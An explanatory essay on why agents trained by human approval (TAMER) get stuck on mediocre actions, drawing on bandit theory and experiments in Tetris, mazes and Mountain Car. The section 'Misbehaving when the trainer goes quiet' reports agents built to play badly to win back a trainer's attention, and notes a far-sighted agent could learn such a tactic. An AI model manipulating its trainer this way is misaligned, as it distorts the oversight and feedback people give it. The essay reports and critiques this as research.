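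*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports an independent reproduction of the grid test from the published code. It confirms the contrast between ordinary training and MONA for a neural network trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It also adds several ways of learning the approval signal, which the original test computed from a policy already known to behave well. This makes the test more like the situation of a TAMER agent, which also has to learn what its trainer approves of. The reproduction does not test the two language-model results, which are the most directly relevant to the systems MONA is meant for.

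## How greedy choice gets stuck

An agent that doesn't explore can settle on one action before it finds out that another would please its trainer more. Knox and Stone argue that this should seldom happen to a TAMER agent. If the agent does something its trainer doesn't want, a good trainer punishes it until the predicted approval falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. But they say the agent needs a non-greedy way of choosing if there are actions that the trainer doesn't know about or whose value she doesn't know.

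When the approval model overrates an action, a greedy agent takes that action, gets feedback on it and lowers the estimate. But the agent avoids actions that the model underrates, so it gets no feedback that would raise those estimates.

### Four ways to settle on a worse action

In the simplest case, the agent never tries the better action. Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a separate estimate that starts at 0. It happens to take the first, and the trainer gives that action 0.5 every time. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.05 after one signal and then approaches 0.5. The second action would receive 1, but its estimate stays at 0, so the agent never takes it.

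Fainter praise won't make the agent switch, because the first estimate stays above 0 as long as the signals are positive. Four signals of −1 will make it switch, because they lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215, 0.094 and then −0.016. But the trainer has little reason to punish an acceptable action unless she knows of a better one.

The trainer may also know of a better behaviour and not bother to teach it. Suppose a robot cleans a room in 12 minutes, and its trainer knows that 8 is possible but is content with 12. Once she stops giving feedback, the approval model stops changing and the robot keeps its slow route. Counting her silence as a rating of 0 would not help. In the two-action example, the estimate for the first action would shrink towards 0 but never fall below the estimate for the second. Whether this agent has failed depends on the standard. It does what its trainer accepts,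 and only a separate measure, such as cleaning time or rows cleared in Tetris, shows that it could do better.

Generalisation can also make the agent avoid a good action. Suppose a simplified Tetris agent chooses between three placements, and its linear model has three features that are each 0 or 1: "by the wall", "makes a hole" and "in the middle".

| Placement | Features present | Trainer's approval | Prediction at first | Prediction after one punishment of A |
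|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | by the wall, makes a hole | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | by the wall | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | in the middle | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent tries A first, and the punishment lowers the weights of both of A's features, the hole and the wall, by 0.1. It then takes C, gets mild approval and stays with C. The trainer objected to the hole, but the wall's lower weight also reduces the estimate for B, so the agent never tries B. Once the estimate for C has reached 0.2, the trainer would have to punish C three times to make the agent try B.

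A few trials of B would also correct this error, but exploration doesn't help if the model can't rank the right action first. Suppose a robot can move to position −1, 0 or 1, and its model predicts approval as w × position + b. Whatever w and b are, the prediction is highest at one of the ends or equal everywhere, so the robot can't learn to prefer the middle, however often it goes there.

Finally, the agent may apply feedback to the wrong action. The Mountain Car agents assumed that a trainer reacts within 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If she takes 0.8 seconds to punish a bad action, the agent applies the punishment only to later actions. One of these may have been the best action available, and its estimate is now below 0. If the agent then tries a mediocre action and she mildly approves, it will keep choosing that action because its estimate is higher. The same thing can happen if the trainer presses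 the wrong button.

### A bandit without a trainer

Statisticians and computer scientists study the same difficulty in the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines. In each round the agent pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, and both otherwise pay 0. The agent tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far.

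With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the good arm gives a reward of 0 on its first trial and the bad arm gives 1. The good arm's average is then 0, and the bad arm's average can fall towards 0 but never reach it, because it always includes the first reward of 1. So the agent never pulls the good arm again. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) cites this kind of failure as the classic example of why bandit algorithms explore.

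There are other ways to fail, so 0.05 is a lower bound. For instance, if neither arm gives a reward at first, an agent that breaks ties at random gets stuck if the bad arm is the first to give one. This adds about 0.018 to the probability of failure.

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. An agent stuck on the bad arm loses an average of 0.4 per round, so the expected regret is at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per round, or 20 over a thousand rounds. Researchers call this linear regret because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With sublinear regret, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

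#### What an informed trainer adds

The bad arm's average reward is 0.5 whether the other arm's is 0.9 or 0, so its rewards carry no information about the other arm. A trainer's feedback on one arm can depend on what she knows about the other. If she knows that the other arm is better, she can punish the agent for pulling the bad one. After a single reward of 1, two signals of −1 lower the bad arm's average to −0.33, and the agent switches.

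How quickly the trainer can redirect the agent depends on how the agent updates its estimates. If the bad arm had returned 1 a hundred times and the agent kept a plain average, she would need 101 punishments of −1 to bring the estimate below 0. With TAMER's updates and a step size of 0.1, an estimate of 1 falls below 0 after seven.

Even if the trainer knows which action is better, the agent will switch to it only if her feedback on the worse action falls below the agent's estimate for the better one. In the flowerbed task, the action values at the start rank the actions correctly but are all positive, so a dog that begins with three separate estimates of 0 will repeat whichever action it tries first. Subtracting a constant from all the feedback changes this.

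| Feedback | Right | Left | Up | Where a greedy dog settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 2 | 4 | 6 | on the first action it tries |
| Action value minus 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | on left or up, whichever it tries first |
| Action value minus 5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | on up |
| Optimal advantage (action value minus 6) | −4 | −2 | 0 | on up |

The constant matters only during learning, when it determines which actions the agent tries. Action values are therefore the right thing for the model to predict once learning is finished, but they can be poor feedback to learn from. Knox and Stone's argument holds only if the trainer punishes every inferior action, even a decent one.

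Such a trainer can also correct some of her own mistakes. If she accidentally punishes the best action once, the agent's estimate for it may drop to −0.1. She then punishes each alternative until its estimate falls below −0.1, and the agent returns to the best action. If a trainer mildly approves of an alternative instead, the agent keeps choosing that alternative and the mistake goes uncorrected.

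The evidence on whether people train like this is mixed. People who saw the dog in MacGlashan and colleagues' study repeat its detour tended to punish it, which would push a greedy agent to try something else. But many participants in Ho and colleagues' study rewarded permitted steps even when they led in the wrong direction, and a greedy agent might keep taking those steps.

### When varied situations do the exploring

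A bandit agent faces the same choice in every round, whereas a Tetris agent keeps getting new pieces. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, called the context, before it chooses an arm, much as a doctor sees a patient's record before choosing a treatment. A treatment that looks worse for one patient may look better for the next, so a greedy agent may keep trying both without any exploration being built in.

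Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that this can be enough. In their model, the context is a vector X of d numbers, drawn anew each round from a fixed distribution. The reward from arm i is X · βᵢ plus random noise, where βᵢ is a fixed vector of weights that the agent doesn't know. The agent estimates each arm's weights by least squares from the rounds in which it chose that arm, and picks the arm with the higher predicted reward.

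They assume that contexts and weights are bounded and that contexts in which the arms are nearly tied are not too common. Their central assumption is covariate diversity. There must be a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{X · u ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the expectation includes only contexts on one side of a boundary through the origin. λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. It is positive only if those contexts vary in every direction.

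With two arms, the agent's current estimates define such a boundary, with u equal to the difference between the estimates. So whatever the estimates are, the agent chooses each arm with at least some fixed probability, and does so in contexts varied enough to reveal all of that arm's weights. Bastani and colleagues prove that the regret after T rounds is then at most a constant times log T. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in this setting.

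Covariate diversity is a stronger condition than it may seem. It holds, for example, if contexts are uniformly distributed over a region around the origin, because an arm that looks worse in context x looks better in context −x, and both can occur. The condition fails if an arm, such as a medical treatment, can have a baseline reward that is the same for every patient. The model represents this baseline by appending a constant 1 to every context. A greedy doctor can then come to believe that one treatment is worse for everybody, and would never prescribe it again.

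Without covariate diversity, or with more than two arms, greedy choice can still reach logarithmic regret with some probability. Bastani and colleagues give a lower bound on this probability under a weaker assumption about the contexts. The bound stays the same or rises when each arm starts with more trials, the rewards are less noisy, there are fewer arms, or the inferior arms are worse by a wider margin. Each of these makes the agent less likely to drop a good arm early, as in the 0.9 and 0.5 example.

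Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem*, do not require contexts to come from a fixed distribution. An adversary chooses them, and random noise of size σ then perturbs them. If every arm has its own feature vector but all arms share one vector of weights, greedy choice needs no initial data. With high probability, its regret over T rounds is at most about

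√(Td) / σ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the noise makes this bound four times as large, and with no noise there is no useful worst-case guarantee. If each arm has separate weights, the agent also needs a few initial observations of every arm. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020), a later analysis of perturbed contexts, finds sublinear regret for a simple greedy algorithm when the weights have a known structure.

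The version with shared weights resembles TAMER in Tetris, where one weight vector w scores the features of every placement. Random pieces change the available placements, so an agent that seldom places one piece by the wall may do so with the next. This could partly explain why greedy choice worked there, but the theorem does not prove it. The board depends on the agent's earlier placements as well as on chance, and the placements lack the random perturbation that the proof requires.

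Greedy choice has some empirical support in contextual bandits. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 datasets, in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them. Slivkins and colleagues call the results of such large experiments mixed, since some settings need exploration.

### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues cover far more kinds of bandit and identify what makes greedy choice fail. The agent knows a set F of possible reward functions, which includes the true function f*. Each function gives the average reward of every arm. The agent starts with some data, and in each round it picks the function in F that best fits all the data so far and takes that function's best arm. The main result assumes that F and the set of arms are finite and that every function has a single best arm.

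A function g in F is a decoy if its best arm, a, is not the best arm under f*, and both functions give a the same average reward:

g(a) = f*(a) < f*(a*),

where a* is the truly best arm. If the agent believes g, it pulls a and observes the rewards that g predicts. More pulls of a cannot show that g is wrong.

In the earlier example, the true averages are 0.9 for the first arm and 0.5 for the second. If the agent thinks that 0.3 and 0.5 are also possible, the function with those averages is a decoy, because it makes the second arm best and correctly predicts that arm's average reward. If the agent instead knows that the two averages sum to 1.4, there is no decoy. An average of 0.5 on the second arm then implies 0.9 on the first, so an agent pulling the second arm can tell that the first is better.

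Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if the true average reward of any inferior arm is enough, given F, to show that the arm is inferior. This is equivalent to having no decoys. They prove two results for rewards with Gaussian noise:

- If the problem is self-identifiable, greedy choice has at most logarithmic expected regret after the initial data, however much of that data there is.
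- If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, there is a positive probability that it chooses the decoy's arm in every later round. Its expected regret is then linear.

The probability of getting stuck may be extremely small, and the constant in the regret bound may be very large. So although the theorem establishes what happens in the long run, it may be of little use for predicting what happens in a fifteen-minute training session.

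Shared features don't necessarily remove decoys. Suppose each action has two features, each either 1 or −1, and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.25. The best action is (1, 1), which earns 0.75. An agent that keeps taking (1, −1) earns 0.25 on average and learns only that the first weight exceeds the second by 0.25. Weights of 0.125 and −0.125 fit this equally well and would make (1, −1) the best action.

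Slivkins and colleagues show that almost all problems have decoys in discretised versions of several standard bandits, including those with linear or polynomial rewards and those in which similar arms have similar rewards. In linear contextual bandits, there are no decoys if each arm's features vary independently of the other arms' and span all d dimensions, because every policy then produces enough data to determine the weights. Even small variations are enough, which helps explain the result for perturbed contexts. If the model assumes only that similar contexts and arms have similar rewards, most problems again have decoys.

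They also find that other algorithms succeed where greedy choice does. In a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm has sublinear regret if it stops choosing an arm once the data are enough to determine the arm's exact average and that the arm is inferior.

### How much of the theory applies to a trainer

These theorems are not about human trainers, but the idea of self-identifiability makes Knox and Stone's argument more precise. Suppose a trainer's average rating is negative for every inferior action but not for the best one. An agent that knows this can recognise any inferior action from its average rating, whatever it believes about the alternatives, so there are no decoys. TAMER does not have this knowledge built in, but starting its estimates at 0 is a rough substitute, because the estimate for a punished action falls below that for an untried one. If the trainer instead gives a mediocre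 action 0.5, the agent can't tell from this rating whether another action would earn 1, so decoys are possible again.

The guarantees do not apply when a trainer's standards change, because they assume a fixed reward function. Rising standards may help an agent escape a decoy. The proof that an agent can stay stuck requires the average reward of the decoy's arm to remain close to its true value forever, and an impatient trainer would lower that average. However, the proof that greedy choice succeeds also needs fixed averages, because the agent fits all its data with one function, which cannot match both old praise and new punishment for the same action.

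Slivkins and colleagues extend their result to problems where the agent chooses a whole policy each round and receives feedback that depends on it. A trainer's feedback could fit this framework even if it depended on the current policy, as long as the same policy always produced the same distribution of feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues' participants did not meet this condition, because their ratings of the same detour depended on the dog's past behaviour.

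Trainers also stop giving feedback, and an agent that can recover only by collecting more data will not recover once its trainer has left. Even if the agent kept receiving approval and had little regret, it might still do the task badly, because regret here measures lost approval, not how many rows the agent failed to clear in Tetris.

### The states an agent never reaches

In the contextual bandits above, the agent's choices do not affect which context comes next. In a maze they do, so an agent that turns the wrong way may get no feedback on the rooms it needs to learn about. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, analyse TAMER's convergence from this angle. They start from Kakade's performance difference lemma, which compares an expert policy π* with the agent's policy π:

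V^π* − V^π = Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q^π(s, a).

The left side is how much more reward the expert earns than the agent. On the right side, d*(s) measures how often the expert visits state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a there, and Q^π(s, a) is that action's value under the agent's policy. Suppose the dog goes right at the start of the flowerbed task but acts correctly everywhere else. The expert earns 6 points and the dog earns 2. Only the start has a nonzero term, Q^π(up) − Q^π(right) = 6 − 2 = 4, which equals the difference in reward.

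The sum runs over the states that the expert visits. An untrained agent in a large task rarely reaches these states. Karalus and Lindner call this a "chicken/egg" problem, because the agent must reach them to learn quickly, but it has to learn how to reach them. They conclude that a gap in performance will remain as long as the two policies visit substantially different states.

This has two weaknesses as a convergence analysis of TAMER. First, the conclusion is too strong, since two equally short routes through a maze visit different cells and earn the same reward. Second, the lemma concerns Q^π, the value of the agent's own policy, whereas TAMER learns the trainer's approval H. Karalus and Lindner state that replacing Q with H changes neither function nor convergence, but they do not prove it. The claim would need an assumption about what approval means, because approval could express action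 values, advantages or comments on improvement, and these lead to different behaviour.

If the trainer judges actions by what the best policy would earn afterwards, the problem is less severe than their argument suggests. The lemma also holds with the two policies swapped, which gives

V^π* − V^π = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

Here d^π(s) measures how often the agent itself visits s, and the bracket is how much worse action a is than the best one. The agent performs as well as the expert if it acts correctly in the states it visits, and those are the states in which its trainer can correct it. When she stops the dog from going right or left, it goes up and she can guide it from there. This fails if she approves of a detour, and even when it works it takes time, because much of her early feedback concerns situations that a competent agent would avoid.

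Karalus and Lindner tested a way to speed this up. After giving negative feedback, the trainer could also give either an action that would have been right in that state or a state in which the agent's action would have been right. They used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a randomly placed goal in a grid. The trainer was a program they had already trained to solve each task.

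Both additions sped up learning overall, mostly in the early stages, and naming a better action helped more than naming a better state. Correct examples unrelated to the agent's current situation helped less. When the researchers made some of the feedback random, naming a better action still helped, but naming a better state had trouble matching plain TAMER.

Plain TAMER, which did not explore systematically, was slow but eventually reached the same maximum reward, so it did not get stuck in these tasks. However, the program could evaluate any action the agent took and kept giving feedback, so the result does not show how the same agent would do with a person who overlooks a better action or stops once she is satisfied.

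## Which departures from greedy choice help

In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues directly tested whether agents learn better if they sometimes try actions that look worse, the obvious remedy when a trainer's punishments don't end a mediocre habit. They had 79 university students train agents to play Tetris. The greedy agents learned better than those that sometimes chose placements they expected the trainer to like less.

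### Misbehaving when the trainer goes quiet

Knox and colleagues were more interested in getting feedback than in finding better placements. They expected that an agent which played badly whenever its trainer's attention drifted would win the attention back, and that the extra feedback would give it a better approval model. They assigned the students at random to three kinds of agent:

- Greedy agents (19 students) always chose the placement with the highest predicted approval.
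- Reactive agents (30 students) chose worse placements when their trainer's feedback became less frequent.
- Yoked agents (30 students) followed the same rule, but each used the feedback record of a student in the reactive group. They misbehaved on a similar schedule, whatever their own trainer was doing.

The agent measured the frequency of feedback as a/b. At each placement it multiplied both numbers by 0.2, then added 1 to b, and added 1 to a only if the trainer had given feedback. If the trainer responds to every placement, a and b both settle at 1.25. One placement without feedback then cuts a to 0.25 and the frequency from 1 to 0.2. A second cuts the frequency to 0.04, and one further signal brings it back to 0.81. The agent therefore reacted almost entirely to the last few placements.

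To choose a placement, a reactive or yoked agent ranked every option by predicted approval and picked out five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the median and the worst. It then drew one of the five at random, and was more likely to draw a bad one as feedback became less frequent.

Knox and colleagues froze each approval model after every 80 placements and tested it in 20 games of greedy play, regardless of its group, because the misbehaviour itself would have lowered the agents' scores during training. The greedy group's models cleared more lines than those of the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the yoked group (p = 0.024), which did not differ significantly from each other.

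The misbehaviour did not clearly increase feedback either. In the full sample, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between groups. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines, starting from the third block of 80 placements, because misbehaviour means little in an agent that plays badly anyway. In this subset, the reactive agents received the most feedback, but their lead over the greedy agents was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The paper's introduction presents the increase as a finding, although the full sample does not support it.

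At the ninth test, 23 of the students' 79 agents cleared at most one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100, while only two cleared between 5 and 20. A group's average therefore depends heavily on how many of its agents learned to play at all. The p-values are also only approximate, because the analysis of variance used to calculate them assumes that scores cluster around each group's mean.

Selecting only successful trainers kept 16 of the 19 in the greedy group but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because dropping one trainer also meant dropping the trainer matched with her. The remaining trainers' agents performed about equally well across the groups. Misbehaviour may have hurt performance mostly by preventing some agents from ever learning the basics, but a comparison of trainers chosen by their results can't establish this.

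Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the greedy group's advantage. The first is that the extra examples were of the wrong kind. A greedy agent collects feedback on placements near the top of its ranking, which helps it tell the best from the second best. Feedback on poor placements helps it tell the mediocre from the bad, which it never needs to do. That feedback may even do harm, since a simple linear model that fits bad placements more closely may fit good ones less well. The second explanation is that misbehaviour frustrated the trainers and made their feedback worse. To separate the two, they suggest relabelling all the agents' placements with one fixed feedback function and retraining the models. If the greedy agents' examples still produced better models, the trainers' frustration could not be the reason.

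This experiment shows the harm from taking many bad actions, but leaves open whether a few well-chosen exploratory ones would help. An exploring agent tries an action because it doesn't know how good the action is, whereas these agents chose by rank. The worst-ranked placement is often one that the trainer has already punished many times in similar positions, so trying it again teaches almost nothing. The trainer's silence triggered these choices, so their timing was also unrelated to what the agent needed to learn.

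### Actions that influence the trainer

Researchers usually divide a learning agent's actions into exploitation, which uses the current estimates, and exploration, which improves them. Knox and colleagues argue that this division is incomplete when the feedback comes from a person, because an agent can also act to change how that person teaches. A reactive agent made bad placements to get more feedback, though it also learned something from them.

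Knox and colleagues cite an earlier example by Nicolescu and Matarić, whose robot kept repeating a failed action to signal that it needed help. They describe the bad placements similarly, as a possible form of communication. They also consider that a trainer who cares about her agent may experience a sudden run of bad play as a punishment for inattention. They claim the first causal evidence that a pupil's misbehaviour attracts a teacher's attention, but that claim rests on the marginal difference among the successful trainers.

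The designers wrote this rule into the agent. A myopic agent would not learn it by itself, because it places no value on the trainer being more attentive later. A far-sighted agent could learn such a tactic if attention led to more praise.

The rule also fails when a trainer stops giving feedback because she is satisfied, as most of the Tetris trainers did in 2009. A reactive agent would have responded with its worst placements. Knox and colleagues caution that an agent able to draw its trainer back in should not always do so, because training takes effort, and suggest that it might do so only when it is unsure of its own decisions.

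A separate experiment tested whether people give less feedback when they know they are teaching, because they settle for a decent result. The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and 30 others that they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents performed about equally well. Bayes factors of 4.67 and 4.28 favoured the hypothesis of no difference. Designers therefore have little to gain from deceiving trainers about their role.

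### Random deviation

The simplest remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for a mediocre action and 1 for a better one, and the agent's step size is 0.1. Its estimate for the mediocre action has settled at 0.5, and its estimate for the better action, which it has not tried, is 0. Each trial of the better action raises that estimate, first to 0.1, then to 0.19, then to 0.27. After the seventh trial it reaches 0.52, and the better action becomes the greedy choice from then on. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent tries the better one in 5% of steps, so seven trials take an average of 140 steps. The trainer has to give feedback on all seven, because TAMER does not update its estimates without it.

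Random actions disrupt more attempts as the task gets longer. In a maze with four actions per cell, an agent that chooses at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1) leaves its preferred route in 7.5% of steps, since a quarter of its random actions are the preferred one. It follows a 19-step route without deviating in only about 23% of attempts (0.925¹⁹). A trainer who has already taught the whole route therefore sees a flaw in most attempts and can't tell whether the agent has forgotten something or is experimenting. If steps are short, some of her punishment for a random step also falls on the good steps next to it.

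Random actions also can't repair a model that misreads its trainer, as the failures of MacGlashan and colleagues' simulated TAMER showed.

### Optimistic starting values

An agent can explore without any randomness if its estimates start too high. Suppose the agent faces the same two actions, but both estimates start at 1. If it happens to choose the mediocre action first, it gets 0.5 and lowers that estimate to 0.95. The untried action now looks better, so the agent takes it, gets 1, and stays with it. It finds the better action in two steps, whereas an agent whose estimates started at 0 would never have found it.

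The starting value only has to exceed what the mediocre action earns, so it can be lower than the best possible approval. If both estimates start at 0.6, the mediocre action's estimate falls to 0.59 and the better action's then rises to 0.64. If they start well above what either action earns, the agent takes longer to settle. For example, when the better action earns 0.8 and both estimates start at 1, the agent returns to the mediocre action four more times before settling on the better one.

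The drawback is that the agent reacts to mild praise as if it were punishment. The trainer gave 0.5 to encourage the action, and the agent left it at once. In a maze with 30 cells and four actions in each, 120 actions start with high values, and the agent abandons each one until it has tried the alternatives. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, warn that this much exploration might frustrate, exhaust and confuse the trainer, because the agent may not respond to her feedback for a long time. It would also sacrifice the fast learning that makes human feedback attractive. They think mildly optimistic values might work but did not test any.

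In a linear model, optimism also fades unevenly. A Tetris agent would need a constant feature with a weight of 1 to predict 1 for every placement. Feedback on any placement changes that weight for all of them, so optimism about untried placements shrinks too.

In an experiment with a different kind of agent, optimistic starting values worked against human guidance. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned approval model to guide Sarsa(λ) in Mountain Car, where every time step gives a reward of −1. A starting value of 0 is optimistic in this task, and Sarsa(λ) did best with it when learning alone. With guidance from the approval model, it almost always did better with a pessimistic starting value of about −120. Knox and Stone traced this to the first few episodes, when the agent took the recommended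 actions and lowered their values because of the negative rewards, while the actions the trainer disapproved of kept their starting value of 0. The agent then had to try all of those actions to discover that they were worse.

### Choosing or asking under uncertainty

An agent can limit its experiments to actions it knows little about by adding an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated approval. Suppose the bonus is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the trainer has rated the action, and both estimates start at 0. After one trial of the mediocre action, that action scores 0.05 + 0.71 = 0.76 and the untried action scores 0 + 1 = 1. The agent then tries the untried action, and its score becomes 0.10 + 0.71 = 0.81. That score never falls below 0.76 afterwards, so the agent stays with the better action.

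With the bonus, an agent still avoids actions it knows are bad, unlike the misbehaving Tetris agents. An action that the trainer has punished 24 times has an estimate of about −0.92 and a bonus of 0.2, so the agent does not choose it. A rule based on rank would place the same action last and choose it whenever the trainer stopped giving feedback.

Counting works only if the agent meets the same situation repeatedly, which hardly ever happens in Tetris. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), used a distance instead. They represented each board as a list of numbers and found the three boards most similar to the current one on which the trainer had given feedback. The agent's uncertainty was a weighted average of the distances to them:

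U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃,

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest. Li and colleagues only displayed this number to the trainer, and left its use in the learning algorithm for future work. As a guide for exploration it would have a weakness, because an unfamiliar board may be unfamiliar for a good reason. A competent player rarely sees tall, ragged stacks and has little need to learn about them. A useful bonus would favour actions that might turn out to be the best, a problem that also arises when developers choose which answers of a language model to show to raters.

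The agent can ask about an uncertain action instead of trying it. Chernova and Veloso built an agent that learns from demonstrations and requests one when it has little confidence in what it has learned. An agent with an approval model could similarly show a placement on the screen and ask for a rating before making it. In the example above, the agent would ask about the untried action, hear that it deserves 1, and raise its estimate without acting. But it would have to give the answer more weight than one ordinary training example, because a single small update would leave the estimate at 0.1.

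### Showing the trainer a graph

In the 2013 experiment, all the agents acted greedily, and only the trainers' screens differed between groups. Li and colleagues recruited 70 people from more than ten countries over the internet and let them train a Tetris agent as often as they liked for seven days. They analysed the 51 who took part properly. Sixteen used the ordinary screen, 19 also saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty, with a new bar for each placement, and 16 saw a graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.

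| Compared with the ordinary screen | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 128% more (p = 0.05) | 220% more (p < 0.02) |
| Placements during training | 274% more (p = 0.076) | 565% more (p < 0.01) |
| Key presses for feedback | 390% more (p = 0.016) | 165% more (p = 0.034) |
| Final lines per game (ordinary screen: 926.5) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) | 1,241.8 (p = 0.267) |

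Both graphs made people train more, but neither had a significant effect on how well the agents played in the end. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the agents improved when trainers saw the performance graph. Their data are compatible with either an improvement or no effect.

Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback, but their agents had the lowest average score. To find out why, Li and colleagues compared the boards on which people had given feedback. Over time, trainers with the performance graph concentrated on a narrow range of boards, while many with the uncertainty graph spread their feedback more widely, including over stacks that were high in the middle and low at the sides. Within the uncertainty group, trainers who kept a narrow focus had better agents. Li and colleagues suspect that people were trying to lower the uncertainty bar instead of teaching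 the agent to clear lines. Knox and colleagues' misbehaving agents may also have learned from feedback on situations that a good player avoids.

The agents in the control group were greedy and had no graph, yet they cleared an average of 926.5 lines per game, about 14 times as many as the greedy agents of 2009 at their peak. Greedy choice therefore can't be what limited the earlier agents to 66 lines. The later agents had 46 features instead of 22, and half of the 46 were squares of the other half. Squares let a linear model give its highest rating to a middle value, such as a moderate column height. The later trainers also had a week instead of one session. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, and a few excellent agents may account for much of the average, as can easily happen in Tetris.

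### Telling or showing the agent what to do

A trainer who knows the better action can tell the agent instead of waiting for the agent to try it. Karalus and Lindner's method lets her add "turning left would have been right here" to a punishment. The model then learns from two examples, the punished action labelled −1 and the suggested action labelled 1. An extra term in the training error also pushes the network's internal representations of the two examples apart.

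Having the trainer name a better action helped more than having the trainer name something that would have been worse, although both helped. Karalus and Lindner did not test this with people. They leave open how a person would enter such feedback and how much mental effort it would take, and they call for studies with human trainers.

Their method lets the trainer name a better action only after she punishes the agent. If she mildly approves of a mediocre action, she can't suggest a better one, and greedy agents tend to get stuck on such actions. The method also helps less as the agent improves, because she punishes it less. Letting her suggest a better action after praise as well would fix the problem with mediocre actions, provided that she knows of a better one.

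A demonstration gives the agent a whole sequence of good actions. In 2019, Li and colleagues tried this in a 30-cell maze like the one in Knox and Stone's experiments. The trainer first steered the agent from the start to the goal once. The agent then used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good. This reward function became the starting point for the approval model, which the trainer then corrected with ordinary feedback.

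The demonstration was meant to help an agent that plans with a tree search, which simulates possible paths from its current position. Like Knox and Stone's local planner, such an agent tends to return to places where it has already received praise. The tree search explores only in simulation, so it can predict where a path leads but not how the trainer would judge a cell she has never commented on. The demonstration provides a rough guess at her judgment of those cells.

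| Discount factor | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feedback that was negative, without demonstration | 82% | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| Share of feedback that was negative, with demonstration | 70% | 66% | 61% | 72% |

At every discount factor, the agents given a demonstration needed significantly less feedback and fewer steps to learn an optimal route. They took three or four attempts instead of five to eight at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, and about one fewer attempt at 0 and 0.7. The feedback count does not include the work of giving the demonstration.

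The only trainer was one of the researchers, who ran ten trials in each condition and continued each trial until the agent had an optimal route. The agents without a demonstration also succeeded, so the demonstration sped up learning but was not necessary for it. The table shows that, without a demonstration, the researcher punished at least three times as often as he or she praised. This was unusual, since nearly all the volunteers in the earlier Tetris and Mountain Car experiments praised more than they punished. Frequent punishment gives a greedy agent the reason it needs to try other actions, so the benefit of demonstrations might be larger or smaller with ordinary trainers.

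### Adding the reward of the task

None of these methods lets the agent detect that its trainer is wrong. If the task has a reward function, the agent can use approval to get started and reward to learn which actions are best. In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of doing this in Mountain Car. From 19 trainers, they chose one whose agent had scored near the middle and the one whose agent had scored best, then used each trainer's finished approval model to guide Sarsa(λ) for 500 episodes.

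In a second study, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested the four most successful methods and added cart pole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. They counted a method as fully successful if it beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the approval model alone, in total reward over the run and in performance at the end. In the table, R is the task's reward, Q is the agent's estimate of long-run reward, and β sets how much the approval model counts.

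| Method | Effect of the approval model Ĥ | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | the agent learns from R + βĤ | met three of the four criteria | no significant effect |
| Q augmentation | Q + βĤ replaces Q in choices and in updates | met three of the four criteria | full success, but behind the two methods below |
| Action biasing | Q + βĤ replaces Q in choices only | full success | full success |
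| Control sharing | with probability β the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ, and otherwise chooses as usual | full success | full success |

The two best methods change the agent's choice of action but not its estimates. Suppose the agent estimates that accelerating left will lead to −100 points and accelerating right to −98, while the approval model gives 1 to left and −1 to right. With action biasing and β = 10, left scores −90 and right −108, so the agent goes left. The approval model's influence fades over time; in the 2010 study, β fell by 2% after every episode. If the estimates did not change, the agent would go left for 114 episodes and then right.

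Reward shaping mixes approval into the quantity the agent is trying to estimate. It changes the agent's behaviour only indirectly, after the altered rewards have changed the estimates, and for a while those estimates are wrong about the task. Knox and Stone conclude that approval helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly, and less when it affects the updates more. Most researchers had nevertheless proposed reward shaping, and the GUIDE agents of 2024 used a version of it.

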